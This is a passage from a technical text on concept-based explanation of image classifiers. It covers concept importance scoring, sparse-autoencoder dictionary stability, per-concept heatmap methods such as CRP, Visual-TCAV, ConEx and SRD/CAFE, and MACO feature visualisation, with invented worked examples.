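A concept can be essential for rebuilding the activations and still have no effect on the decision, as the grass in the Labrador photographs showed. Each method therefore needs a second step. Fel, Boutin and colleagues observed that this step is ordinary attribution with concept amounts in place of pixels. Let $g$ be the part of the network after the chosen layer. Feeding it the rebuilt activations gives a class logit

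$$y = g(uV^{\top}),$$

which is a function of the $k$ amounts in $u$. Any attribution method that can score the inputs of a function can now score the concepts. With $y$ in this form, they adapted seven attribution methods that earlier concept work had not used, among them occlusion, integrated gradients and RISE.

The two existing scores also fit the scheme. The gradient of $y$ with respect to the amount $u_i$ equals $\nabla g \cdot v_i$, which is TCAV's sensitivity before the step that counts signs. CRAFT instead uses total Sobol indices, a tool from statistics for dividing up the variation in a model's output. It multiplies each amount by a random number $M_i$ between 0 and 1, runs the rest of the network many times, and computes

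$$S_i^{T}=\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{Var}(y \mid M_{\sim i})\big]}{\operatorname{Var}(y)} ,$$

where $M_{\sim i}$ stands for all the random numbers except the $i$th. The numerator is the variance that remains on average when every other concept is held still and only concept $i$ moves.

An invented example shows how much these scores can disagree. Suppose a photograph contains three concepts and the Labrador logit is a weighted sum of their amounts.

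| | Hanging ear | Muzzle | Curly coat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount in this image | 6 | 1 | 2 |
| Weight on the logit (the gradient) | 0.5 | 2 | −1 |
| Contribution (amount × weight) | 3 | 2 | −2 |
| Share by Sobol index | 9/17 | 4/17 | 4/17 |

The logit is 3 + 2 − 2 = 3. The gradient ranks the muzzle first, because one more unit of muzzle would raise the logit by 2. But the photograph contains only one unit of muzzle, so deleting it lowers the logit by 2, while deleting the ear lowers the logit by 3. The ear therefore contributed most to the present score. The gradient shows what would change the score, as in the earlier comparison of gradients with attributions.

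For the Sobol indices, the randomised logit is $3M_1+2M_2-2M_3$. A random number spread evenly between 0 and 1 has a variance of 1/12, so the three terms have variances of 9/12, 4/12 and 4/12. Dividing by their sum gives the shares in the table. Calculating the variances squares the coefficients, which removes the minus sign. The muzzle, which supports "Labrador", therefore gets the same score as the curly coat, which counts against it, so Sobol shares alone don't show whether a concept helps or harms the prediction.

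Sobol indices have an advantage when concepts interact. In the previous section's example, where the score is the product of an ear and a muzzle, each has a total index of 4/7. The two indices add up to more than 1 because each includes the effect the concepts have only in combination. Fel, Picard and colleagues also expected Sobol indices to be more reliable than gradients, which are noisy in large networks and get noisier further from the output.

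They tested this with concept deletion and insertion. They set a concept's amount to zero instead of covering segments of the picture, then rebuilt the activations and recorded the logit. On 100,000 ImageNet images, repeated with five random seeds, the logit fell faster when they removed concepts in Sobol order than in TCAV order, and rose faster when they inserted concepts in Sobol order. The result was the same when they extracted the concepts with principal components and two other factorisations, so the advantage came from the scoring and not from CRAFT's dictionary.

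### Which scores are optimal at the penultimate layer

In the penultimate layer, the last one before the logits, we don't have to rely on experiments to compare the scores. The logit is a weighted sum of the layer's activations plus a constant $b$. Writing $w$ for the class's weights and replacing the activations by their reconstruction gives

$$y = \sum_i u_i\,(v_i\cdot w) + b .$$

Each concept contributes a separate term, $c_i = u_i\,(v_i\cdot w)$, as in the table. Fel, Boutin and colleagues prove that amount times gradient, integrated gradients, occlusion and RISE all achieve the best possible results on concept deletion and insertion at this layer. More generally, any score is optimal if it ranks the concepts in order of their contributions $c_i$.

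This is true because linearity rules out interactions between concepts. Deleting the ear lowers the logit by 3 whether or not the muzzle is still there. The best two concepts to delete are therefore the two with the largest contributions, and the best three are those two plus the next largest, so the same ranking is best at every step. (The formal proof treats the sets of deleted concepts as a matroid, a structure on which taking the largest item each time is always optimal.) If the score were instead the product of ear and muzzle, deleting either one would bring it to zero and deleting the other would then change nothing, so neither would have a fixed contribution to rank.

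Deletion in the Labrador example gives the following results, with the area under the curve computed as before.

| Ranking used | Order of deletion | Logit, from start to end | Area (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution | Ear, muzzle, coat | 3, 0, −2, 0 | −0.17 |
| Gradient | Muzzle, ear, coat | 3, 1, −2, 0 | 0.17 |
| Sobol, tie broken the wrong way | Ear, coat, muzzle | 3, 0, 2, 0 | 1.17 |

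The four optimal methods all rank the concepts in the same order as the first row. Amount times gradient, integrated gradients and occlusion each give scores of (3, 2, −2). RISE averages the logit over random masks that keep a given concept. With $b=0$, this average is half of the full logit plus half of the concept's own contribution, which gives (3, 2.5, 0.5).

A second theorem covers μFidelity, a test that deletes random sets of concepts, all of the same size, and correlates the fall in the logit with the sum of the deleted concepts' scores. At the penultimate layer, the same four methods reach a correlation of exactly 1. RISE's added constant doesn't affect the correlation, because every set has the same number of concepts and the constant therefore adds the same amount to each sum.

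The formula also shows a weakness of TCAV at this layer. The gradient $v_i\cdot w$ doesn't depend on the image, so a concept's sensitivity has the same sign on every photograph. The TCAV score can then only be 0 or 1, and every concept with a positive weight scores 1.

The optimality theorems take the dictionary as given and concern the logit computed from the rebuilt activations, so they don't cover whatever the dictionary failed to rebuild. They also don't apply to earlier layers, where concepts interact. When Fel, Boutin and colleagues tried eight attribution methods at four depths of ResNet-50, the later layers gave better average results on deletion, insertion and μFidelity. This conflicts with the reason for CRAFT's recursion, which splits concepts at earlier layers because late layers may blend several patterns into one concept. Late layers allow exact importance scores, but splitting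 a concept at an earlier layer gives up the theorems' guarantee.

### From one image to a class

Scoring the importance of concepts in each image can show whether a network recognises all members of a class in the same way. Fel, Boutin and colleagues find the most important concept in each image. A concept's prevalence is how often it ranks first across the class, and its reliability is the network's accuracy on those images. The invented Labrador photograph would count towards the prevalence of the hanging ear, and towards its reliability if the network classified the photograph correctly.

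They then place the images on a plane with UMAP, using each image's list of importance scores instead of its activations. Neighbouring points are images that the network classified for similar reasons, even if they look different. They call the result a strategic cluster graph.

For the class "lemon", the texture of the peel came first in 90% of the images. The network was much less reliable when another concept, a pile of round yellow objects, came first, and was then right only 40% of the time. The graph also suggested that the network had labelled an orange as a lemon because of its peel, and the roof of a cathedral as a lemon because it was shaped like a lemon wedge.

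A single TCAV score for the whole class would hide such differences. But the labels also lose information, since a concept that ranks a close second on every image has a prevalence of zero. The 40% figure may be based on few images, because three concepts share the 10% of lemon images in which the peel did not rank first. Low reliability also doesn't show that the concept caused the errors, since pictures of piled fruit may be harder to classify.

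### Larger dictionaries and their stability

Sparse autoencoders can learn from far more data than the older factorisations because they train in small batches. In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) trained them on the whole of ImageNet for five vision models, usually with five times as many concepts as the layer had dimensions. At the same sparsity, the autoencoders reconstructed activations more accurately than versions of non-negative matrix factorisation.

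However, the dictionaries changed from one training run to the next, and a concept's importance score means little if the concept disappears when the training is repeated. The researchers trained the same autoencoder four times on the same data, changing only the random seed, and paired concepts across runs to maximise their average similarity. They measured similarity by the cosine of the angle between two concepts, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. For a common type of autoencoder (TopK, which keeps a fixed number of the largest amounts) trained on DINOv2, the average was 0.54. In one case, the second most important concept for "rabbit" had a cosine of only 0.58 with its closest match in another run.

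Fel, Lubana and colleagues interpret such an average, as a first approximation, to mean that half of the concepts survive and the other half are new. The average alone doesn't establish this, since it would be the same if every concept had shifted by a moderate angle.

Their remedy comes from archetypal analysis, a statistical method from 1994. An archetypal autoencoder has to build each concept as a weighted average of real activations, with non-negative weights that add up to 1, whereas an ordinary autoencoder can place a concept anywhere in activation space. In the two-channel example, the activations (5, 1) and (1, 5) could give the concept (3, 3), but never the "ears minus grass" direction (1, −1). Since averaging over hundreds of millions of activations is impractical, the method first summarises them as 32,000 k-means centres. A relaxed version, RA-SAE, lets concepts move a short distance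 from these averages.

| DINOv2, 2,000 concepts | Variance rebuilt | Stability (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| TopK autoencoder | 89.5% | 0.54 |
| Semi-non-negative factorisation | 67.4% | 0.93 |
| RA-SAE | 89.3% | 0.93 |

RA-SAE thus combined the stability of the older factorisation with the autoencoder's reconstruction quality. Part of the improvement may come from how training starts. In the published pseudocode, every concept begins at a k-means centre, so runs that share centres begin with the same dictionary.

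A stable dictionary can still be wrong, so Fel, Lubana and colleagues added two tests with known answers. One checks whether the dictionary contains the directions the classifier uses, which are the class weights $w$ of the last layer. For each class, it finds the concept best aligned with $w$, then averages the alignment over classes, so a perfect score is 1. With 32,000 concepts on ResNet-50, the TopK autoencoder scored 0.31 and RA-SAE scored 0.62. This advantage depends on the settings, since with only 512 concepts on another network, ConvNeXt, the loosest version of RA-SAE scored lower than the TopK autoencoder.

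The other test used collages of four objects, such as different gems, to check whether each object got its own concept. RA-SAE's average accuracy was 94% to 96% across four models, compared with 81% to 83% for TopK. These are simple pictures with as many concepts as objects, an advantage that natural photographs don't offer.

Other researchers have begun to put extracted concepts to work inside a classifier. De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, train a sparse autoencoder on an existing network's activations and then discard concepts that are almost never active. To decide how many they can discard, they measure

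$$1-\frac{L(\hat a)-L(a)}{L(0)-L(a)},$$

where $L$ is the original network's prediction loss with its real activations $a$, with the rebuilt activations $\hat a$, or with all activations set to zero. If these losses were 1.0, 1.3 and 7.0, the dictionary would recover 95% of the performance. They remove the rarest concepts as long as this figure falls by no more than about one percentage point. This is a deletion test applied to many concepts at once, and it can keep a concept that is rare but important.

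After a language model has named the remaining concepts and labelled example images, De Santis and colleagues train a new layer to detect the concepts and a sparse linear classifier to turn them into class scores. They report higher accuracy than earlier models of this type when each decision uses the same number of concepts. Because the classifier is linear, each concept's contribution to the new model's score can be calculated exactly, as in the Labrador example. The original network may still reach the same label in another way.

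## Finding the image regions behind each concept

An importance score measures how much a concept mattered to a decision, but not which part of the image was responsible. An ordinary heatmap combines the effects of all concepts, so several methods draw a separate heatmap for each one.

These heatmaps can measure different things. A map for the Labrador's hanging-ear concept could mark where the concept is active, the pixels that made it active, or the pixels that raised the Labrador score through that concept. These regions can differ even when all the calculations are correct.

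### Following relevance back through one channel

*From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) introduces CRP, a method that splits the ordinary heatmap by channel. CRP extends layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), an older attribution method that starts from a class's logit and distributes it backwards through the network.

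Let $a_i$ be the activation of unit $i$ and $w_{ij}$ its weight into unit $j$ of the next layer. Unit $i$ then adds $z_{ij}=a_iw_{ij}$ to the total $z_j=\sum_i z_{ij}$. If unit $j$ has relevance $R_j$, LRP gives each lower unit a share in proportion to what it added:

$$R_{i\leftarrow j}=\frac{z_{ij}}{z_j}\,R_j,\qquad R_i=\sum_j R_{i\leftarrow j}.$$

The shares $z_{ij}/z_j$ add up to 1, so the total relevance stays the same from layer to layer and the pixel scores add up to the logit. (This is exact only if the network adds no constants to $z_j$.)

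CRP changes one step of this procedure:

1. Run the picture through the network and record every activation.
2. Choose a class and start with its logit as the only relevance.
3. Apply the LRP rule back to the layer that contains the concept.
4. Keep the relevance of the chosen channel at all positions, and set the relevance of every other channel to zero.
5. Apply the rule again from there to the pixels.

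The fourth step multiplies $R_j$ by $\delta_{jc}$, which is 1 if unit $j$ belongs to the chosen channel $c$ and 0 otherwise. The calculation takes about as long as one ordinary backward pass. A user can also select several channels at once, or channels in different layers.

In an invented example, a network has three pixels and two channels. The pixels lie on a dog's ear, muzzle and back, and have values of 2, 1 and 1. An ear-shape channel adds the first two, which gives 2 + 1 = 3. A fur channel multiplies the three pixels by 0.5, 1 and 2 and adds the results, which gives 1 + 1 + 2 = 4. The Labrador logit is twice the ear-shape activation plus the fur activation, or 6 + 4 = 10. The channels' relevances are therefore 6 and 4, the same as their activations times gradients.

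| Labrador | Ear pixel | Muzzle pixel | Back pixel | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ear-shape map | 4 | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| Fur map | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Ordinary LRP map | 5 | 3 | 2 | 10 |

The ear pixel supplied two thirds of the ear-shape activation, so it gets two thirds of that channel's relevance of 6. The two concept maps add up to the ordinary map because each pixel's relevance is a sum over channels, and the mask selects one term of that sum. The total relevance in each map is also that concept's importance.

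Now suppose the same network computes the "tiger cat" logit as twice the fur activation minus the ear-shape activation, which is 8 − 3 = 5.

| Tiger cat | Ear pixel | Muzzle pixel | Back pixel | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ear-shape map | −2 | −1 | 0 | −3 |
| Fur map | 2 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Ordinary LRP map | 0 | 1 | 4 | 5 |

The ear pixel contributed 2 in favour of "tiger cat" through the fur channel and 2 against it through the ear-shape channel. These contributions cancel in the ordinary map, so the pixel appears to have no effect.

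Achtibat and colleagues found a similar pattern in VGG-16, an older image classifier. Four of its channels responded to mostly the same buttons in a photograph of a remote control. For the label "remote control", the two channels for round buttons had positive relevance, a channel for keyboard layouts had negative relevance, and the fourth had none. For a photograph of a laptop and the label "laptop", the signs were almost reversed. Someone looking only at where the channels were active might have merged all four into one "button" concept.

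In another example, the ordinary heatmap for a northern flicker, a type of woodpecker, mostly highlighted the head. In the separate maps, a "red spot" channel and a "black eyes" channel highlighted the head, while two channels for dots highlighted the torso. The dotted texture had the most relevance. The researchers chose these names after looking at example images, which they selected by relevance instead of activation.

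CRP treats a channel as a concept. Achtibat and colleagues acknowledge that this is a simplification, because several channels may encode one concept together. Conversely, if a channel responds to both cats and cars, its map will mix the two.

Achtibat and colleagues also tested whether the channels they identified affected the output. On a photograph of a safe with a watermark, they selected the 20 channels with the most relevance inside the watermark and switched them off one after another. The channels helped the classification but weren't decisive. This test supports the ranking of channels within a region, but it doesn't check the outline of any single channel's map. In a user study, people given CRP maps and example images were better at detecting that a classifier relied on a black border than people given any of four ordinary heatmaps. The maps and examples always appeared together,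 so the study can't separate the maps' contribution from that of the examples.

### Differentiating through a factorisation

CRP can mask a channel because the channel is part of the network. By contrast, no unit in the network computes the amount of a CRAFT concept. CRAFT finds the amounts $u$ by fitting its fixed dictionary $V$ to the activations $a$:

$$u(a)=\arg\min_{u\ge 0}\ \tfrac12\lVert a-uV^{\top}\rVert^2 .$$

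To trace a concept to pixels with gradients, we need to know how fast its amount changes with each activation. Fel and colleagues compute these rates by implicit differentiation, which means differentiating the conditions that every solution has to meet instead of going back through the steps of the solver. Under these conditions, either a concept's amount is positive and a tiny change in it would not reduce the error, or its amount is zero and only a negative value would reduce the error further. The pseudo-inverse, a standard tool for solving $a\approx uV^{\top}$, would also give such rates, but it ignores the requirement that amounts can't be negative.

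The two-channel example from the previous section shows why the constraint matters. The concepts were (5, 1) for ears and (1, 5) for grass, and the activations (4, 2) gave amounts of 0.75 and 0.25. One more unit of grass activation would lower the ear amount by 1/24, because the grass amount would rise and account for more of the ear activation. If the activations are (5, 0.5), however, the pseudo-inverse gives a grass amount of about −0.10. CRAFT doesn't allow negative amounts, so it uses 0, and the grass amount stays at 0 when the activations change slightly. Only the ear concept can then account for extra grass activation, so the ear amount rises by 1/26 per unit. The pseudo-inverse would still give −1/24, which has the wrong sign.

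The chain rule takes care of the rest:

$$\frac{\partial u_i}{\partial x}=\frac{\partial u_i}{\partial a}\,\frac{\partial a}{\partial x},$$

where $x$ stands for the pixels. Any gradient-based attribution method can now explain a concept's amount in place of a class score. Fel and colleagues use Grad-CAM, which averages the gradient over each channel, multiplies the channel's activation map by that average and adds up the results. Occlusion works too, with the fall in the concept's amount in place of the fall in the class score.

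For example, a ResNet-50 labelled a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon "shovel". The two most influential concepts CRAFT found were "dirt" and "ski pants", and its maps showed where each occurred. Training pictures of shovels often contain people clearing snow, so the network apparently mistook the spacesuit for winter clothing.

A CRAFT map shows which image regions account for the amount of a concept, whereas a CRP map shows which regions account for the part of a class score that passed through a channel. The grass in a Labrador photograph can therefore have a bright CRAFT map even if it hardly affects the label, and the reader needs the separate importance score to tell. CRAFT's maps also need not add up to the ordinary heatmap.

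The method assumes that activations are never negative and that a weighted sum of concepts can describe them. The factorisation may also have several solutions, each with its own maps. Fel and colleagues saw little variation between runs in their deletion and insertion tests, but those tests checked the importance scores, not the maps. The most direct evidence on the maps comes from an experiment in which people learned to predict a classifier's answers. Adding the maps to CRAFT's concepts helped them on a husky-versus-wolf task but made little difference on two others.

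### Heatmaps for concepts with names

Extracted concepts may not include the one a user wants to check. De Santis, Campi and colleagues (2024), in *Visual-TCAV*, start from a concept that the user defines with example images, about 30 in several of their experiments. They subtract the average activations of random images from those of the examples, then average over positions. The result is one weight $c_k$ for each channel $k$. With $a_{p,k}$ again standing for the activation of channel $k$ at position $p$, the concept's map is

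$$M_p=\max\Big(0,\ \sum_k c_k\,a_{p,k}\Big).$$

Visual-TCAV rescales this map so that typical values in the random images become 0 and typical values in the concept images become 1. The map shows where the concept is active, whatever the class. For its contribution to a class, the method calculates integrated gradients $G_{p,k}$ for the layer's activations, starting from a baseline of zeros. It keeps only the positive values and scales them so that they add up to 1 for the class whose logit rises most above the baseline, and to proportionally less for other classes. The concept's score is then

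$$A=\sum_p \hat M_p\sum_k \hat c_k\,G_{p,k},$$

where $\hat M_p$ is the rescaled map and $\hat c_k$ the positive channel weights divided by the largest one. Evidence counts only if it lies in a channel associated with the concept and at a position where the concept is active. In one photograph, a network had mistaken an ox for a dalmatian, and the "spotted" concept accounted for more than half of the dalmatian evidence.

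Unlike CRP's scores, these don't add up to the logit. "Car" and "wheel" share channels and positions, so the same evidence can count towards both. The user therefore can't tell from the total whether an important concept is missing.

De Santis and colleagues tested the scores on classifiers they had trained to recognise cucumbers, taxis and zebras. In some training sets, they had marked a share of the images with a coloured letter for the class. They then put the wrong letters on test images and measured how far accuracy fell, to gauge whether a network relied on the letter or the object. Visual-TCAV's scores largely agreed with these results, while ordinary TCAV scores remained high for both the letter and the object. One network did not use the zebra's "Z" and had learned to predict "zebra" whenever the other two letters were absent. Visual-TCAV correctly gave the "Z" a score of almost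 zero. The experiment tested the maps only indirectly, through their role in the score.

*ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026) automates the choice of examples. The language model GPT-4o lists visual attributes of each class, such as "yellow beak" for a hornbill. A segmentation model that accepts text descriptions then searches photographs of the class for these attributes. ConEx keeps the attributes that occur in at least 15% of the photographs and cover enough of the object, which left 3,602 concepts for ImageNet.

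ConEx builds each concept vector from 100 image segments that show the attribute and 100 that show other attributes. It hides the rest of the picture at every layer of the network, so that the background doesn't affect the vector. The concept heatmap uses almost the same formula as Visual-TCAV, with LRP scores $R_{p,k}$ in place of integrated gradients:

$$C_p=\hat M_p\sum_k \max(0,c_k)\,R_{p,k}.$$

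ConEx combines the concept maps into a single heatmap by taking their weighted sum. To find each concept's weight, it blanks out the regions where that concept is strongest and measures how far the class probability falls. A fall from 0.90 to 0.45 gives the concept a weight of 0.5.

Elisha and colleagues compared this heatmap with eight ordinary attribution methods on three convolutional networks. On ImageNet and a collection of bird photographs, it had the best insertion and deletion scores for all three networks. They also replaced LRP inside ConEx with other attribution methods and compared each version with the same attribution method on its own. The table gives the results for ResNet-50 on ImageNet, with areas in per cent.

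| Attribution method | Insertion alone (higher is better) | Insertion inside ConEx | Deletion alone (lower is better) | Deletion inside ConEx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 47.54 | 56.99 | 15.49 | 9.84 |
| Grad-CAM | 54.92 | 58.68 | 12.68 | 8.92 |
| IIA | 58.39 | 58.96 | 9.48 | 8.65 |

SHAP divides the score among parts of the input with a rule from game theory, and IIA accumulates gradients along a path. With LRP, ConEx scored 59.21 on insertion and 8.34 on deletion. When Elisha and colleagues built the concept vectors the way Visual-TCAV does, these scores worsened to 56.98 and 10.61.

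The combination beat its attribution method alone in every row, but the gain in insertion was more than nine points for SHAP and only about half a point for IIA. Some of the gain may also come from how ConEx weights its concepts. ConEx blanks out regions and records the fall in probability, which is very close to what the deletion test does. Every version compared here keeps that weighting, so these comparisons don't show how much the concepts contribute without it.

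Insertion and deletion test the combined heatmap, so good results don't establish that the map labelled "yellow beak" is correct. Two other tests come closer to checking individual concepts. FunnyBirds is a set of artificial birds whose parts researchers can remove one at a time, so the effect of each part is known. ConEx scored 0.64 for correctly identifying the important parts, compared with 0.61 for the next best method, but it had an advantage because the researchers gave it the benchmark's own five parts as concepts. In a study with 58 people, participants saw one highlighted concept in a photograph and had to match it to one of five sets of examples. They were right 72% of the time with ConEx and 58% with ACE, where guessing would give 20%. This shows that the highlighted regions match the examples, but not that the network used them.

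ConEx also assumes that a language model can name the relevant concepts and that they lie mainly on the object. Elisha and colleagues consider the resulting freedom from background shortcuts an advantage. But if a classifier recognises Labradors by the lawn, CRP could assign relevance to a channel that detects grass, whereas ConEx probably wouldn't have grass in its list of concepts.

### Active in one place, evidence in another

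Visual-TCAV and ConEx enlarge a layer's map to the size of the image and overlay it on the image. An activation in the upper left of the layer then appears in the upper left of the image, as if the evidence for it came from there.

Enlarging a concept's map to the size of the image assumes that each position in the map corresponds to the same place in the image. This is roughly true in a convolutional network, where each position receives information only from a surrounding area of the image, called its receptive field. In late layers the receptive field may cover the whole image, but most of the influence usually comes from a smaller region near its centre. The enlarged map is therefore blurred, but usually in the right place.

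There is much less reason to expect this in a vision transformer. It cuts the picture into square patches and represents each as a list of numbers called a token. Its attention layers then replace every token with a mixture of information from all the others, near or far. A token that began as a patch of lawn can soon contain mostly information about the dog.

Suppose a feature has a strength of 10 in the dog's patch and 1 in a lawn patch. An attention layer replaces the lawn token's value with 80% of the dog's value plus 20% of its own, which gives 8 + 0.2 = 8.2. It replaces the dog token's value with half of each, which gives 5 + 0.5 = 5.5. The feature is now strongest on the lawn, although 8 of the 8.2 came from the dog, so even an accurate map of activations would highlight the wrong patch.

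Many vision transformers also have a class token, which gathers information from the whole picture and doesn't correspond to any patch, so a feature of this token has no active location to show. De Santis and colleagues give the mixing of tokens as a reason their maps would be less reliable in transformers, and leave transformers for later work. ConEx can build concept vectors for transformers but doesn't produce heatmaps for them.

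### Tracing each position to its pixels

In *From Local to Global to Mechanistic*, Kim, Han and Kwak (2026) address the problem by pairing each pointwise feature vector with its instance-specific effective receptive field. The pointwise feature vector, their basic unit, is the list of all channel activations at one position, or a single token in a transformer. The effective receptive field is a heatmap of the pixels that produced the vector in that image. In the example above, the heatmap for the lawn token would highlight the dog.

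For convolutional networks they calculate these heatmaps with sharing ratio decomposition (SRD). The vector $v_j$ at one position, taken before the nonlinear function, is a sum of contributions $\hat v_{i\to j}$ from positions in the layer below. The sharing ratio measures how much of $v_j$ each contribution supplies in the direction of $v_j$ itself:

$$\mu_{i\to j}=\frac{\hat v_{i\to j}\cdot v_j}{\lVert v_j\rVert^{2}} .$$

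The ratios add up to 1 because the contributions add up to $v_j$. For example, if $v_j$ is (3, 4), the sum of (4, 4) from one position and (−1, 0) from another, its squared length is 25 and the ratios are 28/25 = 1.12 and −3/25 = −0.12. The second ratio is negative because that position's contribution has a small component in the direction opposite to $v_j$.

If $E_i$ is the heatmap of the vector at position $i$, the heatmap one layer up is

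$$E_j=\sum_i \mu_{i\to j}\,E_i .$$

The calculation starts at the input, where each pixel's heatmap contains only that pixel, and continues upwards layer by layer. LRP divides relevance among individual units, while SRD divides it among whole vectors, so an SRD heatmap describes everything at a position. If a position contains both an ear and grass, its heatmap mixes the evidence for both. The heatmap can represent a single concept only when that concept dominates the vector.

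To make a heatmap for a class, SRD adds up the heatmaps of the last layer, weighted by each position's contribution to the class score. It calculates these weights with a version of Grad-CAM that subtracts the average over all classes and keeps only positive results. This calculation uses gradients, although Kim and colleagues describe SRD as gradient-free.

They compared SRD with 12 other methods on 752 ImageNet images. Fidelity is their measure of faithfulness, and stability measures how much the heatmap changes when they add random noise to the image. The table shows SRD at two resolutions alongside some of its closest competitors.

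| Method and map size | VGG-16 fidelity (higher is better) | VGG-16 stability (lower is better) | ResNet-50 fidelity | ResNet-50 stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SRD, 28 × 28 | 0.206 | 0.406 | 0.142 | 0.375 |
| LayerCAM, 28 × 28 | 0.199 | 0.423 | 0.135 | 0.486 |
| SRD, every pixel | 0.069 | 0.099 | 0.082 | 0.104 |
| LRP, every pixel | 0.098 | 0.182 | 0.012 | 0.105 |
| Guided backpropagation, every pixel | 0.022 | 0.100 | 0.022 | 0.112 |

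(LayerCAM is a relative of Grad-CAM that can use earlier layers, and guided backpropagation is a gradient method that discards negative signals.)

SRD had the best score in every column, but its coarser maps had the highest fidelity while its pixel-level maps were the most stable. It led the next best method by only 0.007 for fidelity on both networks and 0.001 for stability. On VGG-16, pixel-level LRP had higher fidelity than pixel-level SRD.

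SRD also works with nonlinear functions other than ReLU. On CIFAR-100, a set of small labelled pictures, Kim and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 with each of six functions, and SRD had the highest fidelity every time. With GELU, for instance, it scored 0.128, compared with 0.095 for the next best method.

The researchers also tested SRD against deliberate manipulation of its heatmaps. For 100 pairs of images, they altered one image to push its heatmap towards that of the other, while keeping the change too small for a person to notice and the output of VGG-16 nearly the same. SRD's heatmaps changed less than those of five other pixel-level methods, by two measures of image similarity. The researchers gave every position in the last layer the same weight, so the test covered the tracing to pixels but not the class weights borrowed from Grad-CAM.

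### CAFE and scattered features

In vision transformers, the concepts usually come from sparse autoencoders, and some of their features are active in several distant places at once. Kim and colleagues explain these features with Concept-Anchored Feature Explanation (CAFE), which passes relevance from one feature's activation back through the autoencoder's encoder and the transformer to the image patches. CAFE uses AttnLRP, a version of LRP for attention layers, rather than SRD. The resulting heatmap serves as the feature's label.

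Kim and colleagues applied CAFE to the image encoder of CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions. One feature, which they called "Despair", was most active on an irrelevant patch of background, but the CAFE heatmap highlighted spilled pills elsewhere in the picture. For another feature, the most active patches seemed arbitrary, while the heatmaps highlighted three round objects in one picture, two dogs and a person in a second, and the digit 3 on a ball in a third. They interpret this feature as "Three". They could also explain a class-token feature, which drew on green areas all over the picture.

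To test the heatmaps, they placed patches on a blank picture in order of importance and measured how quickly the feature's original activation returned. The activation generally returned faster when they added patches in CAFE's order than when they started with the patches where the feature had been most active. Of the four attribution methods they tried, AttnLRP gave the best results, closely followed by integrated gradients.

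This insertion test checks the location of the evidence more directly than the tests of CRP, CRAFT or Visual-TCAV, because it changes the picture and measures the effect on the concept itself. It has the same baseline problem as other insertion tests, and it doesn't check whether the features are named correctly. The patches that restore the "Three" feature may be the right ones even if the feature responds to something other than number, such as a particular arrangement of objects. Like CRAFT's maps, CAFE explains a feature's activation but doesn't show whether that feature affected the model's final output.

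## Giving concepts a meaning through generated images, examples and names

Kim, Han and Kwak named the "Three" feature by looking at its heatmaps and choosing a word that seemed to fit. Researchers have to interpret every extracted direction in some such way. They can generate an image that activates the direction, collect real images that activate it, or attach a word to it.

### Fixing the magnitudes and searching the phases

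Feature visualisation usually penalises unnatural images, but it is hard to write a penalty that describes what natural images look like. Chris Olah's group got better results in 2017 by changing how the program stores the image. A Fourier transform describes an image as a sum of waves, from broad ones that carry large shapes to fine ones that carry detail. The group optimised the waves instead of the pixels and amplified the broad ones. They also rotated and shifted the image at random during optimisation, so that the result would still excite the target after small changes.

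This worked on VGG with about a dozen such transformations. In *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) report that it fails on newer networks regardless of the number of transformations. When they generated images for all 1,000 ImageNet classes of a vision transformer, the high-frequency components were much stronger than in real photographs.

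Their method, MACO, prevents this by fixing the strength of every wave. A wave has a magnitude $r$, which is its contrast, and a phase $\varphi$, which is the position of its crests. MACO sets each magnitude to its average over natural images and searches only for the phases:

$$\varphi^{*}=\arg\max_{\varphi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\Big[\mathcal{L}_v\big(\tau(\mathcal{F}^{-1}(r\,e^{i\varphi}))\big)\Big],\qquad r=\mathbb{E}_{x}\,|\mathcal{F}(x)| .$$

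Here $\mathcal{L}_v$ is the score to maximise (such as the activation along a concept $v$), $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ turns the waves back into an image, and $\tau$ is a random transformation. The choice of phases is based on experiments in which people recognised objects mainly by phase.

An invented row of four pixels shows how much the phases alone can change an image. The row is the sum of a broad wave of magnitude 1 and a fine wave of magnitude 0.5, and a pixel value of 0 is medium grey.

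| Phase of broad wave | Phase of fine wave | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| π/2 | π | −0.5 | 1.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 0 | π | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1.5 | 0.5 |

Changing the phases moves the bright pixel or replaces it with a dark one. But no choice of phases gives strong stripes that alternate from pixel to pixel, because the fine wave can't exceed 0.5. In a full-sized image, the same limit prevents high-frequency static.

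The procedure is short:

1. Compute the average magnitudes $r$ once, from a collection of natural images.
2. Choose random phases, and set a mask $\alpha$ to zero.
3. Build the image from $r$ and the phases, crop it at random and add a little noise.
4. Compute the score and its gradient, and move the phases in the direction that raises the score.
5. Add the absolute size of the gradient at each pixel to $\alpha$.
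6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 (256 times in the published tests), then return the image and the mask.

The search has half as many quantities to adjust as the earlier Fourier method, and no penalty weight to tune.

The fifth step costs almost nothing, since the chain rule already needs the pixel gradient to find the phase gradient. Its result is

$$\alpha=\sum_n\left|\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_v(x_n)}{\partial x_n}\right| ,$$

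where $x_n$ is the image at step $n$. This is an attribution map of the generated image, similar to SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of one image. MACO uses it as a transparency mask, so regions with low totals fade out and the reader is less distracted by the repeated patterns that often fill generated images. The images in MACO's sum are successive stages of a search that begins with random phases, and the early stages count as much as the late ones. A region can therefore stay visible because it mattered early on. The mask also says nothing about where a concept occurs in a photograph, which still takes a concept attribution map.

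### What the scores reward

Fel, Boissin and colleagues compared MACO with the Fourier method on 500 images, each generated to maximise the logit of one ImageNet class. Their plausibility score measures how far a generated image lies from real images of its class in the network's intermediate layers. FID, a standard measure for image generators, uses another classifier's features to compare the generated images as a group with real ones. The transfer score is the percentage of generated images that other classifiers assign to the intended class, and the table gives its range over six classifiers.

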